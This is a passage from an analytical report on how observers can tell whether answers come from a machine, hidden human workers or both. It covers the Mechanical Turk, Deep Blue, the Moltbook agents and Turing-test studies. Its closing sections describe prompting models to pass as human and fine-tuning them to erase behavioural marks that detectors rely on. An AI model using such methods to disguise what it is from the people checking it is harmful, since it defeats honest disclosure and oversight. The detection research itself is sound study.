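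A company that hides its workers might also invent users, so an observer would want independent evidence that the users exist. But OpenAI would have to be exaggerating its user count a thousandfold for 2,500 typists to do the work. On the same assumptions, a small service with 10,000 weekly users would need only 21 typists, which an observer could hardly rule out.

Cost is a weaker limit than it might seem. At $3 an hour, 2.5 million typists would cost about $16 billion a year, which a very large company might be able to pay. At $60 an hour, perhaps a more realistic rate for people who can answer questions about tax law, the total would be over $300 billion. To use cost as evidence, a customer has to know the price and estimate how long a person would need for each answer. If the service charges ten cents for an answer that would take an expert an hour, a hidden team would lose money on every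 one. A start-up might accept such losses for a few months to impress investors, but would struggle to sustain them for years as it grew.

Large teams also find it hard to keep a secret. If each worker has a 1% chance per year of revealing the arrangement, independently of the others, a team of ten has about a 90% chance of keeping the secret for a year (0.99^10), and a team of 500 has less than a 1% chance (0.99^500). Years without a leak are therefore evidence against a large team, at least if workers know about the arrangement and outsiders would hear of a leak. A company can weaken this evidence by dividing the work into small tasks and sending them through a contractor, so that workers don't know what the tasks are for and may think, for example, that they are marking practice exams.

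The last limit is human skill. If an answer is better than anything people could produce, people did not produce it alone. The observer has to know roughly how good the best people are, since a team can hire specialists and give them plenty of time. She should also choose the problem herself, because otherwise the owner could multiply two large primes and claim that his machine had factored the result. And she has to allow for ordinary tools, since a team using a strong chess program could play better than any unaided human.

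These limits are most useful in combination. An expert could write any one of a thousand good answers if she had a day, but no plausible team could write all thousand, in fifty fields, within a minute. However, the customer should not multiply the likelihood ratios for speed, volume and simultaneous conversations as if they were independent, because a team large enough to pass one of these tests is more likely to pass the others.

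### People who handle only the hard cases

A company whose machine works most of the time needs people only for the remaining cases, and a small team may be enough for those. In the OpenAI example, 2,500 typists could write one reply in a thousand. This kind of selective intervention is therefore the main objection to inferring automation from human limits.

Suppose that the customer starts with a probability of 0.2 for an automated system, 0.5 for a hidden team working alone and 0.3 for a composite. She sends a large batch of varied questions and gets good answers much faster than a team could write them. She judges this result 0.9 probable from an automated system, 0.01 from a team and 0.9 from a composite. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood and dividing by the total, 0.455, gives her new probabilities:

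| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated system | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| Hidden team | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| Composite | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.59 |

She had thought a hidden team was the most likely explanation, but she can now almost rule it out. The probabilities of full automation and a composite have both doubled, so the odds of full automation against a composite are still 2 to 3, as they were before the test. Another million fast answers would not change those odds if a composite were just as likely to produce them.

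The likelihoods are equal only if people intervene rarely. If an operator had to approve every reply, as at Julie Desk, the composite would be nearly as slow as a team, and the fast batch would be strong evidence against it too. Only composites in which people see just a few of the questions remain plausible.

To distinguish these from full automation, the customer has to ask questions that would probably go to a person. Suppose people take over a fraction f of the questions and never finish in under ten seconds. If all n of her questions get complete answers faster than that, nobody took over any of them. If handovers are independent, the chance that a composite hands over none of her questions is (1 − f)^n. When people take over one question in a thousand, she has a 37% chance of missing them with a thousand ordinary questions. If she can find questions hard enough for people to take over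 one in five, about as often as Julie Desk's operators corrected the machine, twenty questions reduce that chance to about 1%.

Uniformly fast, good answers to both easy and hard questions could therefore raise the odds that a system is automated. If an observer starts with odds of 2:3 and judges such answers 0.6 probable from an automated system and 0.03 probable from a machine with hidden human help, the likelihood ratio is 20. Her odds rise to 40:3, a probability of about 93%. People might still have been standing by, but if nobody had time to intervene, they contributed nothing to those answers while the machine was running.

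The answers have to be fast as well as uniform. If every answer takes ten minutes, the timing is uniform, but a person has time to help with any of them. The company might also have the machine open with general remarks while a person works out the difficult part, so the customer should time how long that part takes to arrive. She should also use new questions, because people could study the machine's failures overnight and store better answers for the next day.

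Slow answers to hard questions are only weak evidence of people, since many automated systems also take longer on them. It would be more suspicious if hard questions took longer at weekends, or if a few dozen of them at once created a long queue while easy questions still got instant answers. Quick mistakes suggest automation. If the service immediately gives an absurd answer that any person would have corrected, probably nobody was checking that conversation, so an owner who hides such mistakes may be hiding some of the best evidence that the machine works alone.

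Timing helped answer a similar question about Moltbook, an online forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Its agents seemed to be founding a religion and declaring their hostility to humanity. They posted far more than a few people could have typed, but this did not show that they were acting on their own. Security researchers found that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the forum's 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each.

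Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used the timing of posts to look for human influence. The agents' software woke them at regular intervals, typically of four hours or more, so an agent that nobody prompted should have posted fairly regularly. Li measured irregularity by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by their average length. Among 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which Li classed as autonomous, and 54.8% scored above 1, which he took as a sign of human influence. The rest were unclear. None of the six viral phenomena he traced began with a clearly autonomous agent. In a simple check, features of the posts' content, such as promotional language, showed no significant relation to their timing.

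Li tested the method on posts made after a 44-hour shutdown, when owners had to log their agents in again. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. This fits his interpretation, since people who were steering their agents would have noticed the restart sooner. But attentive owners would also have logged in early if they were only watching, so the result does not prove that they wrote or prompted the posts. Li also accepts that a person could make an agent's timing look autonomous by prompting it at regular intervals. Regular posting is therefore weaker evidence of automation than a fast answer to a new and difficult question, because people can keep to a schedule much more easily than they can answer such a question in two seconds.

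## The case for judging the whole arrangement, people included

Speed, timing and volume help an observer separate a machine from the people behind it, but some philosophers and computer scientists doubt that she needs to separate them. If good answers appear in the text window, they would say, then whatever produces them is good at answering, and it matters little whether that is a machine, a team or both. Their reasons differ considerably, and not all of them apply to a hidden team.

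### Producers that no test can separate

One reason is that ability is what something can do, so two producers that nobody can tell apart are equally able. Mitropolsky (2026), in *What is Intelligence?*, bases a definition on this idea, in which any agent, B, can judge any other agent, A. The judge talks, with equal chances, either to another B or to an A pretending to be a B, and guesses which it was. A counts as at least as intelligent as B if the guess is right with probability at most 1/2 + ε, for some small ε (55% if ε is 0.05). If A can pass for B but B cannot pass for A, A is strictly more intelligent.

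Mitropolsky argues that we can only observe things from outside, so two situations that no observation could distinguish are "one and the same". He compares this to pseudorandom numbers, which a program generates by fixed rules. If no practical test can tell them from truly random numbers, they work just as well for encryption or any other practical use.

The comparison is good, but it supports only a limited conclusion. If encryption worked worse with pseudorandom numbers than with random ones, that failure would distinguish the two. Similarly, a hidden team is as good as a machine for any purpose that would not expose the difference. Someone who wants a single answer may have no way to expose it, but a buyer who plans to send a hundred times as many questions would expose it by sending them. Mitropolsky's own test would miss this difference because it consists of a conversation and he ignores,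 for now, how much time and computing an agent needs.

Mitropolsky's ranking also applies to whatever is answering, wherever its boundaries are, so Block's radio would rank as high as the clever person at the other end. The ranking also depends on who is judging. A customer who can't tell a machine from a team of lawyers may just be a poor judge of tax advice. Mitropolsky can prove that if A ranks at least as high as B, and B as high as C, then A ranks as high as C, but only for a special class of agents and a modified test.

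### Systems that understand what nobody in them does

Philosophers of mind have argued for decades about whether a system can understand something that none of the people in it understands. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagines being locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which symbols to pass out in response to those that come in, based only on their shapes. Without knowing it, he is answering questions about a story as well as a native speaker would. He has done everything a computer running the same program would do and still understands no Chinese, so he concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding.

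According to what Searle calls the systems reply, he is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, and it is the whole system that understands Chinese. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* names Daniel Dennett, Douglas Hofstadter and Ray Kurzweil among the many who have defended this reply. Block was one of the first. His defense is consistent with his low opinion of the list machine, because he objected to how little processing it did, and the program in Searle's room might do a great deal.

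Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know the Chinese word for a hamburger. The computer scientist John McCarthy disagrees in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), where he calls the man Mr. Hyde and the process in the man's head Dr. Jekyll. He says that Hyde understands no Chinese but Jekyll does, provided that Jekyll meets certain other conditions for understanding. Searle thinks that this kind of reasoning would also let us say that his stomach understands things, since it processes information at some level of description.

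The point that the encyclopedia attributes to the philosopher David Cole is the most useful one for someone worried about hidden people. If we ask the room how tall it is or what it had for breakfast, the answers will not be Searle's. His memories, beliefs and personality have no effect on them. Any other careful clerk could take his place without making the answers worse. But if we replaced the lawyers behind the text window with clerks who knew no tax law, the answers would no longer be good.

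A person hidden inside a machine may supply the skill or only the labour. In the 1940s Turing wrote a chess program for a person to carry out by hand, and that person did not need to know how to play. If someone had followed those instructions inside the Mechanical Turk, the chess would have come from the program. Defenders of the systems reply have a case for crediting that whole system with understanding chess, but in the actual Turk it was the hidden operator who understood the game.

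Block tested the same idea with a much larger group, in an argument against functionalism, the view that a mental state such as pain is whatever plays a certain causal role, regardless of what it is made of. *Troubles with Functionalism* describes a body like ours with a crowd of little men in its head. Each has one small job. For example, when the card on a bulletin board reads G and a particular light comes on, one man presses a particular button and changes the card. Together they reproduce the causal organisation of a human mind. In a second version, a billion people with two-way radios do this for an hour. A functionalist should say that the whole system has a mind, but Block doubts that it feels anything.

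The Soviet writer Anatoly Mickevich had used a similar idea in a 1961 story. In a stadium, 1,400 mathematics students spend four hours doing small calculations on binary numbers and passing on the results. The next day they learn that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. Mickevich's hero concludes that a machine's simulation of thinking is not thinking. A defender of the systems reply could instead conclude that the stadium as a whole could translate Portuguese, even if no individual student could do so.

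Block shows that Hilary Putnam's rule against such systems excludes too much. Putnam, an early functionalist, stipulated that nothing capable of feeling pain could consist of parts that were each capable of it, so a swarm of bees would not count as one creature in pain. Block imagines tiny people who fly spaceships that behave exactly like our electrons and protons. If you lived among this matter for a few years, your body would come to consist mainly of it, and you would presumably still think and feel. Block suggests that what matters is how the minds of the parts contribute to the working of the whole. The tiny pilots' thoughts contribute to yours only by moving particles, whereas the lawyers' knowledge of tax law contributes nearly everything to the answers in the text window.

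### Whether any AI works alone

Another argument is that no machine exists separately from the people involved. Birhane and van Dijk (2020) argue in *Robot Rights?* that systems that look autonomous are always "human-machine systems". Low-paid workers label the images these systems learn from, and ordinary people have done some of this work unpaid by solving reCAPTCHA puzzles, which Google used to collect training data. Skilled staff have to step in when a system fails. The paper cites Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more advanced an automated system is, the more crucial the human contribution becomes.

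Birhane and van Dijk argue against giving rights to robots, partly because it is hard to say where the robot ends and the people begin. They therefore agree with defenders of the systems reply that we should look at the whole arrangement. Unlike those defenders, they would not say that a room full of people and rule books understands Chinese. They see machines as things people use and live with, and they want credit and blame to go to people.

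They are right that a company can hide a lot of human work by calling a system "autonomous". But most of their examples concern work done before a system runs, and people depend on earlier work too, as Turing pointed out about teaching. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) cites the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's argument that human intelligence belongs to a "collective brain" that accumulates knowledge over generations, rather than to the individual mind. Even if Henrich is right, we can still ask whether people helped a system while it ran, just as an examiner can ask whether a student had help during an exam.

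### Judging machines as we judge people

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in Nature, Chen, Belkin and two colleagues at the University of California San Diego (2026) defend judging by behaviour and conclude that current language models already have general intelligence. Johnson, who described the article for the university, says they sort the evidence into three tiers: ordinary conversation, expert work such as winning olympiad gold medals, and revolutionary discoveries. They judged that the leading models had reached the first two. Their main argument, quoted in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, is that we don't look inside other people's heads to check that they understand, but "infer it from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving", and we should treat machines the same way.

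With another person, however, we usually know a good deal before she says anything. There is one body in front of us, and nobody is hidden inside it. In a comment on the Daily Nous article, the philosopher Tim Maudlin objects that this knowledge is part of our evidence. He says it matters that a human being produced the answer, and that knowing she had no phone is better still. He compares this to shopping for fruit, where a quick look is normally enough, but not if we know that many people have been making convincing imitations.

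Some rough numbers show how much the background knowledge matters. Suppose an examiner thinks there is a 50% chance that a candidate knows the subject, and a 0.1% chance that she doesn't know it but has a hidden helper. The candidate has a 90% chance of giving good answers if she knows the subject or has a helper, and a 1% chance otherwise. After good answers, the examiner should be about 99% confident that she knows the subject. Now suppose a customer thinks there is a 50% chance that a machine can answer by itself, and a 40% chance that it can't and people are answering for it. If the chances of good answers are the same as in the examiner's case, getting them should raise the customer's confidence in the machine only from 50% to about 55%.

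We also stop relying on behaviour alone with people when they have a reason to cheat, which is why schools supervise exams. Searle concedes that if a robot behaved just like a person, it would be rational to believe it had a mind, as long as we knew nothing more about it. But he thinks that if we then found a man inside, moving its limbs by matching symbols he didn't understand, we would think of the robot as a mechanical dummy. A functionalist might disagree, but presumably even a functionalist would credit the replies to the man if he understood every question and composed every reply himself.

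This doesn't weaken the conclusion in Nature much, because Chen and colleagues are discussing well-known language models. The largest of these services would need millions of typists, so a hidden team is very unlikely. But the argument fails for an unfamiliar service with a few thousand customers, where an observer has to find out who is answering before she can treat the answers as evidence of the machine's intelligence.

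Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a reply in Nature, argues that we have no rival explanation for intelligent behaviour in people, whereas language models are built to predict the next token, and this known mechanism is enough to explain what they do. That conclusion seems hasty. A hidden lawyer would be an alternative source of a good answer, but token prediction is only a general description of how the machine produces one, and it doesn't explain why the machine gets a particular tax question right. Leon Bergen, one of the four San Diego academics, told Johnson that researchers lack a detailed account of how these abilities emerged. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that researchers can now add evidence about a model's internal workings to evidence from its behaviour. They can only do this if there is a model to examine.

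### When the source matters

People often accept an answer without asking where it came from. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, notes that someone who accepts the AI-written overview at the top of a Google search treats it like a knowledgeable person's reply, and he doesn't think this is necessarily bad. Accepting an answer this way may be sensible for a customer with one question.

Suppose the tax service receives 1,000 questions a day. Its machine answers 800 and passes the hardest 200 to about seven lawyers, who spend fifteen minutes on each. The machine and the lawyers are each right 98% of the time on the questions they handle. A customer who asks whether she can deduct the cost of a home office therefore has little reason to care which of them answers, unless she minds a stranger reading about her finances.

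A bank that wants to offer the service to its own customers, who would send 100,000 questions a day, has to care. Suppose that the machine costs two cents an answer, that a lawyer costs $60 an hour and works seven and a half hours a day, and that the machine alone would get only 30% of the hard questions right. If the bank believes the service is fully automated, its estimates will be badly wrong:

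| | If fully automated | With lawyers on one question in five |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers now | 98% | 98% |
| Lawyers needed for 100,000 questions a day | 0 | about 670 |
| Daily cost at that volume | $2,000 | about $302,000 |
| Correct answers if the lawyers leave | 98% | about 84% |

The difference would show in other ways too. If the bank bought a copy of the software, it would get only the machine, which is right 84% of the time. If the original service received ten times its usual questions the day before a filing deadline, its seven lawyers would need more than nine working days to answer the hard ones.

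Philosophers and computer scientists can accept all of this, because they usually leave such matters out on purpose. Block says that running very slowly shouldn't affect whether a system has a mind, and Chen and colleagues don't count speed, efficiency or profitability as part of intelligence. They may well be right about minds and intelligence, but the bank is trying to work out what it would be buying.

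Legal responsibility depends less on who wrote the answer. Birhane and van Dijk hold that machines can't take the blame and that companies must not use them to escape it. On that view, a customer who loses money because of bad advice has a complaint against the company whether the advice came from a lawyer or a program. But a regulator who wants to prevent the next mistake needs to know whether to examine the software or the lawyers' workload.

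The source also matters for forecasting progress. An observer who credits the machine with the full 98% will overestimate it now and may later miss its improvement. If a year later the machine can handle 95% of the questions as well as the lawyers did, the service will still be right 98% of the time, but the bank will need about 170 lawyers instead of 670.

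## Whether the style of an output reveals its maker

An observer may hope to tell from an output's style whether a machine or a person made it. People tend to expect machines to be regular and literal, and either to make no mistakes or to make stupid ones. If machines and people reliably differed in these ways, the customer at the text window could tell who wrote a reply by reading it, without timing anything or opening hundreds of sessions.

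Two famous attempts to infer human involvement from a chess machine's play went wrong in different ways. In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe concluded that a person was hiding in the Mechanical Turk. He was right, but one of his main reasons was false. In 1997, the world champion Garry Kasparov suspected that a grandmaster was helping IBM's Deep Blue computer. He had noticed something real about the computer's play, but nobody has produced good evidence that it had help.

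### The Mechanical Turk

Wolfgang von Kempelen first showed the Turk in 1770, at the court of Empress Maria Theresa. It was a life-sized figure in Ottoman robes, seated at a cabinet with a chessboard on top. Before a game, the presenter opened the cabinet's doors one after another to show clockwork and empty space. As the doors opened, the player hidden inside moved out of view on a sliding seat, which pushed dummy machinery into the space he had left. Magnets in the chess pieces pulled on smaller magnets under the board, so he could see where his opponent had moved. He made his reply on a pegboard by candlelight, and levers moved the Turk's arm to match.

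The Turk won most of its games but lost to some strong players, including François-André Philidor, one of the two best of his time. Poe saw it in Richmond, Virginia, after a later owner, Johann Maelzel, had brought it to America. He wrote in the Southern Literary Messenger that he suspected a man was hidden inside, partly because the Turk sometimes lost, whereas a pure machine "would always win". Poe thought that an inventor who had found the principle by which a machine could play chess would only have to extend it to make the machine win a game, and extend it further to make it win every game. He considered it highly improbable that the inventor would have stopped before that point.

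A true chess machine can lose. A chess program looks a limited number of moves ahead and estimates who stands better in the positions it reaches, and it could always look further or estimate better. For decades, programs that ran without human help lost to good players. Poe treated a single defeat as conclusive evidence of a hidden man because he in effect gave a true machine no chance of losing. Any chess machine that someone could conceivably have built in 1836 would have lost far more often than the Turk did. The Turk's defeats were therefore, if anything, slight evidence for a machine, and the evidence for a hidden man was how well it played.

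Poe made a similar mistake about timing. The Turk took longer over some moves than others, and he argued that a pure machine would have moved at regular intervals, because its maker could easily have made it do so. Deep Blue normally spent about three minutes on a move, but it spent about fifteen on the move that most disturbed Kasparov.

Poe did better when he watched how the figure moved. The cloth over the Turk's left shoulder always stirred about two seconds before its arm reached for a piece. In a test Poe described, the opponent makes a move and Maelzel copies it onto the Turk's own board. When the shoulder stirs, the opponent takes his move back before the arm starts. The arm stays still, although Maelzel has his back turned and has changed nothing on the Turk's board. Poe inferred that someone other than Maelzel could see the opponent's board and was controlling the arm. A modern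 machine with a camera could also have stopped its arm, but a machine of the 1830s could not, so the test was strong evidence at the time.

He also observed that the Turk shook its head and rolled its eyes only when its next move was obvious. An inventor who wanted a machine to look thoughtful would have made it do this in difficult positions instead. A man hidden inside, however, would be too busy in those positions to work the head and eyes.

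The New-York Spectator's *Notice of Maelzel's Chess-Player*, published that June, pointed to a simpler clue in the essay. Maelzel travelled with an attendant named Schlumberger, who had no obvious duties and was always missing during games. When Schlumberger fell ill in Richmond, the exhibitions stopped. He was a chess master and one of the Turk's operators. An observer could correctly infer a hidden player from his absences without any theory of how machines play.

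Poe's inference was also easier because no machine of his time could play chess, so almost any competent game was evidence of a human player. In 1997 the best player and the best machine were about equally strong, and the quality of a game was very little help in telling which of them had played it. Today a program on a phone can beat the world champion, so chess far above the human level is evidence of a machine.

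### Deep Blue's second game

IBM's Deep Blue lost a match to Kasparov in 1996 and played him again in New York in May 1997. By then it could examine roughly 200 million positions a second, and IBM had hired a grandmaster, Joel Benjamin, to work full-time on its chess knowledge. Kasparov won the first game comfortably. In the second, Deep Blue slowly restricted his play until he resigned after its 45th move.

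Deep Blue's 36th and 37th moves, 36.axb5 and 37.Be4, made Kasparov suspicious. Deep Blue could have won two pawns with its queen. Silver (2015), in *Deep Blue's cheating move*, explains that programs of the time were notorious for grabbing material and that Kasparov liked to offer them pawns as bait. Taking the pawns here would have let Black advance another pawn and activate his pieces. Deep Blue instead exchanged a pair of pawns, then used its bishop to block the pawn that Black needed to advance. The grandmaster John Nunn, who annotated the game that year, wrote that most computers went for the pawns without hesitation.

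After the third game, Kasparov was asked whether he suspected human intervention. According to Chabris in *Brave New Chess World*, he replied that it reminded him of Diego Maradona's illegal goal against England in 1986, which Maradona had credited to the hand of God. Kasparov thought that only the world's top players could have found the bishop move, yet the machine had blundered near the end of the game. It had allowed him to force a draw by perpetual check, a chance he also overlooked when he resigned. If a grandmaster chose a few moves and the machine chose the rest, one would expect play that was brilliant at the critical moment and careless elsewhere.

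*Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997) explains both the brilliant move and the blunder by a single limit on how far ahead the machine could search, without assuming a grandmaster's help. Deep Blue at first preferred the queen move. When a deeper search lowered its evaluation of that move, it went on searching for a quarter of an hour until it settled on the bishop move, which kept its gains without giving Black any play. All of this was within its search depth, but the drawing line lay just beyond it.

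The long pause alone doesn't help us choose between the explanations, since fifteen minutes is also enough time to consult somebody. A log of the moves the program considered and how it rated them would help. If the log showed that the program rated the queen move lower as it searched deeper, that would directly support Schaeffer and Plaat's account.

IBM handled the logs badly. Kasparov asked for them during the match, and after the fifth game he wanted the arbiter to seal them so he could examine them later. IBM agreed to place a copy with a neutral party, according to the news report *Deep Blue Defeats Kasparov in Game 2*. After the match, IBM gave him the log of the second game, but as Chabris reports, his spokesman said this did not contain the information they needed. In *Time* later that month, Kasparov complained that he still hadn't received the complete printouts. A reader's comment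 under Silver's article, posted in Benjamin's name, says that IBM eventually put the logs on its website. The commenter attributed IBM's conduct to indifference rather than the guilt others suspected, and asked why IBM should have to "prove a negative". Another reader replied that IBM could have altered the logs before publishing them.

The delay is weak evidence of cheating. A company with a hidden grandmaster would have wanted to keep the logs from Kasparov, but so would an honest one, because the logs would have shown him how the machine chose its moves while he still had games to play. This excuse became much weaker once the match was over. The appeals committee and almost all independent observers found no cheating. Schaeffer and Plaat point out that IBM, as both opponent and sponsor, was paying the officials, but they do not doubt the officials' integrity, and they note that the arrangement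 had not bothered Kasparov in 1996, when he won.

Kasparov's side tried to reproduce Deep Blue's moves by giving its positions to Fritz, a commercial program running with about a thousandth of the power, his computer adviser, Frederick Friedel, told the New York Times for *What Deep Blue Learned From Grandmasters* (1997). Fritz found 80% of the moves within a minute or so and most of the others after six or eight hours. Even with substantial hints, it never found perhaps 1% of them, or two or three of the roughly 260 moves Deep Blue made in the match. These moves mystified Kasparov, who said, "I have to imagine human interference, or I want to see an explanation."

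If Fritz could not find a move, that shows only that Fritz would not have played it. By 2015, according to Silver, the leading programs Houdini, Stockfish and Komodo all chose Deep Blue's 36th move, so a machine could find it. Komodo also found that the queen move would have been good if White had followed it with the same bishop move instead of taking pawns, so White had more than one way to win.

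This later analysis disproves Kasparov's premise that no machine would play this way, which he had based on his extensive knowledge of weaker chess computers. It doesn't prove that nobody helped, because a grandmaster might have liked the same moves. An example with invented numbers shows how much the premise mattered. Suppose someone starts with odds of 1 to 100 that Deep Blue had secret help, and thinks a helped machine would play these moves half the time. If he also thinks an unaided machine would play them once in a thousand games, the likelihood ratio is 500 and his odds become 5 to 1 in favour of cheating. If he thinks an unaided machine would play them half the time too, the ratio is 1 and his odds stay at 1 to 100.

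He was right, though, that something in the play was human. Benjamin had spent months playing Deep Blue and taking notes on its weaknesses, which the programmer Joe Hoane then used to change the code. Rooks attack along files, the columns of the board, once no pawns stand in the way. Whenever Deep Blue could exchange pawns to open a file for a rook, it did so too early. Benjamin wanted the program to count a rook as well placed while it was still behind the pawn, so that Deep Blue could delay the exchange.

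Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed the machine's chess chip, describes the solution in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Feng-Hsiung Hsu* (2005). The team built in a bonus for keeping the option of opening a file, and he cites the second game as an example of its effect. Deep Blue had both rooks lined up behind its a-pawn by move 25, but it did not open the file until move 36, with the first of the two suspicious moves. Months before the game, people had supplied the idea of waiting, and the machine applied it to a position that none of them had seen. By the definitions used here, Deep Blue was an automated system whose style showed the influence of the people who taught it.

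Schaeffer and Plaat thought that if the game were part of a Turing test, few people would guess that the computer was playing White. Chabris predicted that chess masters who had never seen the second or sixth game would take White for a grandmaster and Black for a computer, although the computer played White in both.

### People behind the curtain and machines in disguise

When Kasparov was asked at the end of the match whether he was accusing IBM of cheating, he said he had no idea what was happening "behind the curtain". Researchers sometimes have a hidden person play the part of a computer system so they can learn how people would use it before it is built. In these *Wizard-of-Oz studies*, named after the man behind the curtain in the story, participants believe they are using a machine while a hidden experimenter produces some or all of its responses. In the early 1980s, for example,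 IBM researchers studied how people would dictate letters to a "listening typewriter" by having a typist in another room type what they said.

Such a study also tests, on a small scale, whether hidden people can pass as a machine. In one, 10.4% of participants suspected that a person was behind the machine, which is some evidence that people could fake an automated service. But the participants had little reason to be suspicious, and an experimenter playing a machine normally tries to sound like one. A buyer about to spend a lot of money would probably look harder.

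Even the 10.4% who suspected a hidden person may not have recognised a human style. Checking this would require knowing how many people suspect a hidden person when they are using a real machine. If 2% did, suspicion would be about five times as likely with a person present as without one, which would make it evidence worth taking seriously. If 10% did, suspicion would be almost no evidence of a person.

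In a Turing test, a machine tries to pass as a person. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California San Diego published a version close to Turing's original. An interrogator held two five-minute text conversations at the same time, one with a person and one with a machine, then decided which was the person. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, interrogators picked it as the human 73% of the time. They picked Meta's Llama 3.1, given the same instructions, 56% of the time, and ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, 23% of the time.

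The interrogators had to choose one of the two, and they picked GPT-4.5 with the persona 73% of the time, so it was 2.7 times as likely as the real person to be judged human. Without the persona, its share fell to 36%. Much of what the interrogators took for humanity was a manner the model could adopt or drop on instruction. The customer at the text window therefore has less reason to take a witty, casual reply as a sign of a person. People may once have been more likely than machines to write that way, but a company can now ask its machine to do so.

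Jones, Bergen and two colleagues had already tested judges who could read conversations but not ask questions. They gave new judges transcripts from an earlier Turing test and asked them whether each witness was a person or an AI. In the *displaced* version, the judges were people who had not taken part in the conversations. In the *inverted* version, which Stuart Watt had proposed in 1996, the judges were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Both kinds of judge were less accurate than the interrogators who had asked the questions, and their overall accuracy was below chance. The human judges, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 all judged the best GPT-4 witness to be human more often than they judged the real people to be human.

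A judge who finds no difference between people and machines should be right about half the time. One who is consistently right less often than that has found a difference but is misreading it, and would do better by reversing every verdict. The transcripts apparently contained marks of their source, but the judges associated them with the wrong source. Reversing the verdicts wouldn't work for long, though, because the next model or set of instructions might leave different marks.

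These results also fit Shieber's advice to ask the questions oneself. The interrogators could follow up a doubtful answer, while the later judges had only someone else's questions.

### The Process Turing Test

People may judge style poorly because they attend to the wrong things. A statistical program could compare many small habits that no reader would notice. Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Process Matters More Than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, using 30 short tasks, most of them from cognitive psychology. They call the approach a *Process Turing Test*.

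They recruited 100 people online and kept the results of the 97 who had no technical problems. They also ran three AI agents through the tasks 50 times each. The agents were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all 2025 models that their makers have since replaced. People and agents used the same web pages. At each step an agent received a picture of the screen and returned an action, such as clicking a particular spot, which a program carried out. No task had more than ten trials or took longer than a minute.

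For each task, the researchers recorded one measure of performance, such as accuracy or points, and several measures of how the participant went about it. In the Iowa Gambling Task, for example, participants draw cards from four decks, two of which are riskier than the others. The measures of how they play include how often they stay with a deck after winning, how often they switch after losing and how much they explore early on. In memory tasks, the measures include whether someone remembers the beginning and end of a list better than the middle, as people tend to.

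People and automated agents did about equally well on CAPTCHAs, puzzles in which a website asks visitors to click, for example, every picture of a bus. But they clicked the pictures in different orders, and the order was enough to tell them apart reliably.

On 13 of the 30 tasks, the researchers found no statistically significant difference in performance between people and agents. They then trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many simple decision trees, to tell the two groups apart on each task. They tested it on runs left out of the training and reported its success as an *AUC* (area under the curve).

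If the program scores every run for how human it looks, the AUC is the probability that a random run by a person scores higher than a random run by an agent, with ties counting as half. A program that guesses has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1. AUC stands for "area under the curve". Lowering the score needed to count as human makes the program accept more of the people but also more of the agents. The curve plots the proportion of people accepted against the proportion of agents accepted, and the area under it equals the probability defined above.

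| | Process measures | Performance alone |
|---|---|---|
| 13 tasks with matched performance | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| 17 tasks with different performance | 0.87 | 0.80 |

If the scores of people and agents followed bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.88 would mean that a cut-off halfway between the curves classified about 80% of each group correctly. The AUC is not itself the percentage of runs that the program gets right. A verdict of "agent" would then be about four times as probable for an agent as for a person, so a reader who had put the odds of an agent at 1 to 4 would now consider them even. With an AUC of 0.55, the cut-off would classify about 54% of each group correctly, and the same verdict would barely change the reader's odds.

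The choice of tasks exaggerates the contrast between 0.88 and 0.55. The researchers picked out the 13 tasks because performance did not distinguish people from agents on them, so a program that saw only performance was bound to do badly. On the other 17, where performance did differ, the gap was much smaller. The more impressive result is that the process measures worked about equally well on both sets of tasks.

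Rmus and colleagues use "output" more narrowly than this report does, to mean a single score. An observer with a full list of the cards somebody drew could work out how often that person switched decks after losing, even without watching the game. This report therefore counts such habits as output evidence, like the moves of a chess game. Other habits, such as the path of a computer mouse, are process evidence. The study therefore gives some support to the idea that style reveals its maker, if the observer has a complete record of many small choices and a program trained on known examples.

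Some of the marks may come from the agents' equipment. The agents saw the screen as still pictures, which probably explains why they did badly on several tasks with moving images. A separate program did their clicking, so measures of click precision partly reflect that program, which a developer could change in an afternoon.

### Training the marks away

Rmus and colleagues next asked how hard it is for a machine to acquire human habits. They compared the agents with Centaur, a language model that other researchers trained on more than ten million human choices from over 160 psychology experiments. Since Centaur can only read text, they used three tasks that can be written as text: the gambling task, a card-sorting task with a hidden rule that changes without warning, and a task in which participants pay to uncover information before deciding.

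They measured the distance between each model and people by *Cohen's d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. Averaged over the process measures, it was 1.65 for Claude, 1.36 for GPT-5, 1.07 for Gemini and 0.44 for Centaur. They also trained a new random forest to tell the 97 people from ordinary models. It classified at most 20% of the three agents' runs as human, compared with 44% of Centaur's.

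Then they trained five open models of different sizes in two ways. The first taught a model to predict each choice that a person had made in the task. This brought the average distance down to 0.40, about the same as Centaur's. But small errors in single choices can add up to an unnatural pattern over a whole run, so the second method also penalised the model for unnatural patterns. It minimised

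L = L_choice + λ Σ w_k [(f_k − μ_k) / σ_k]²

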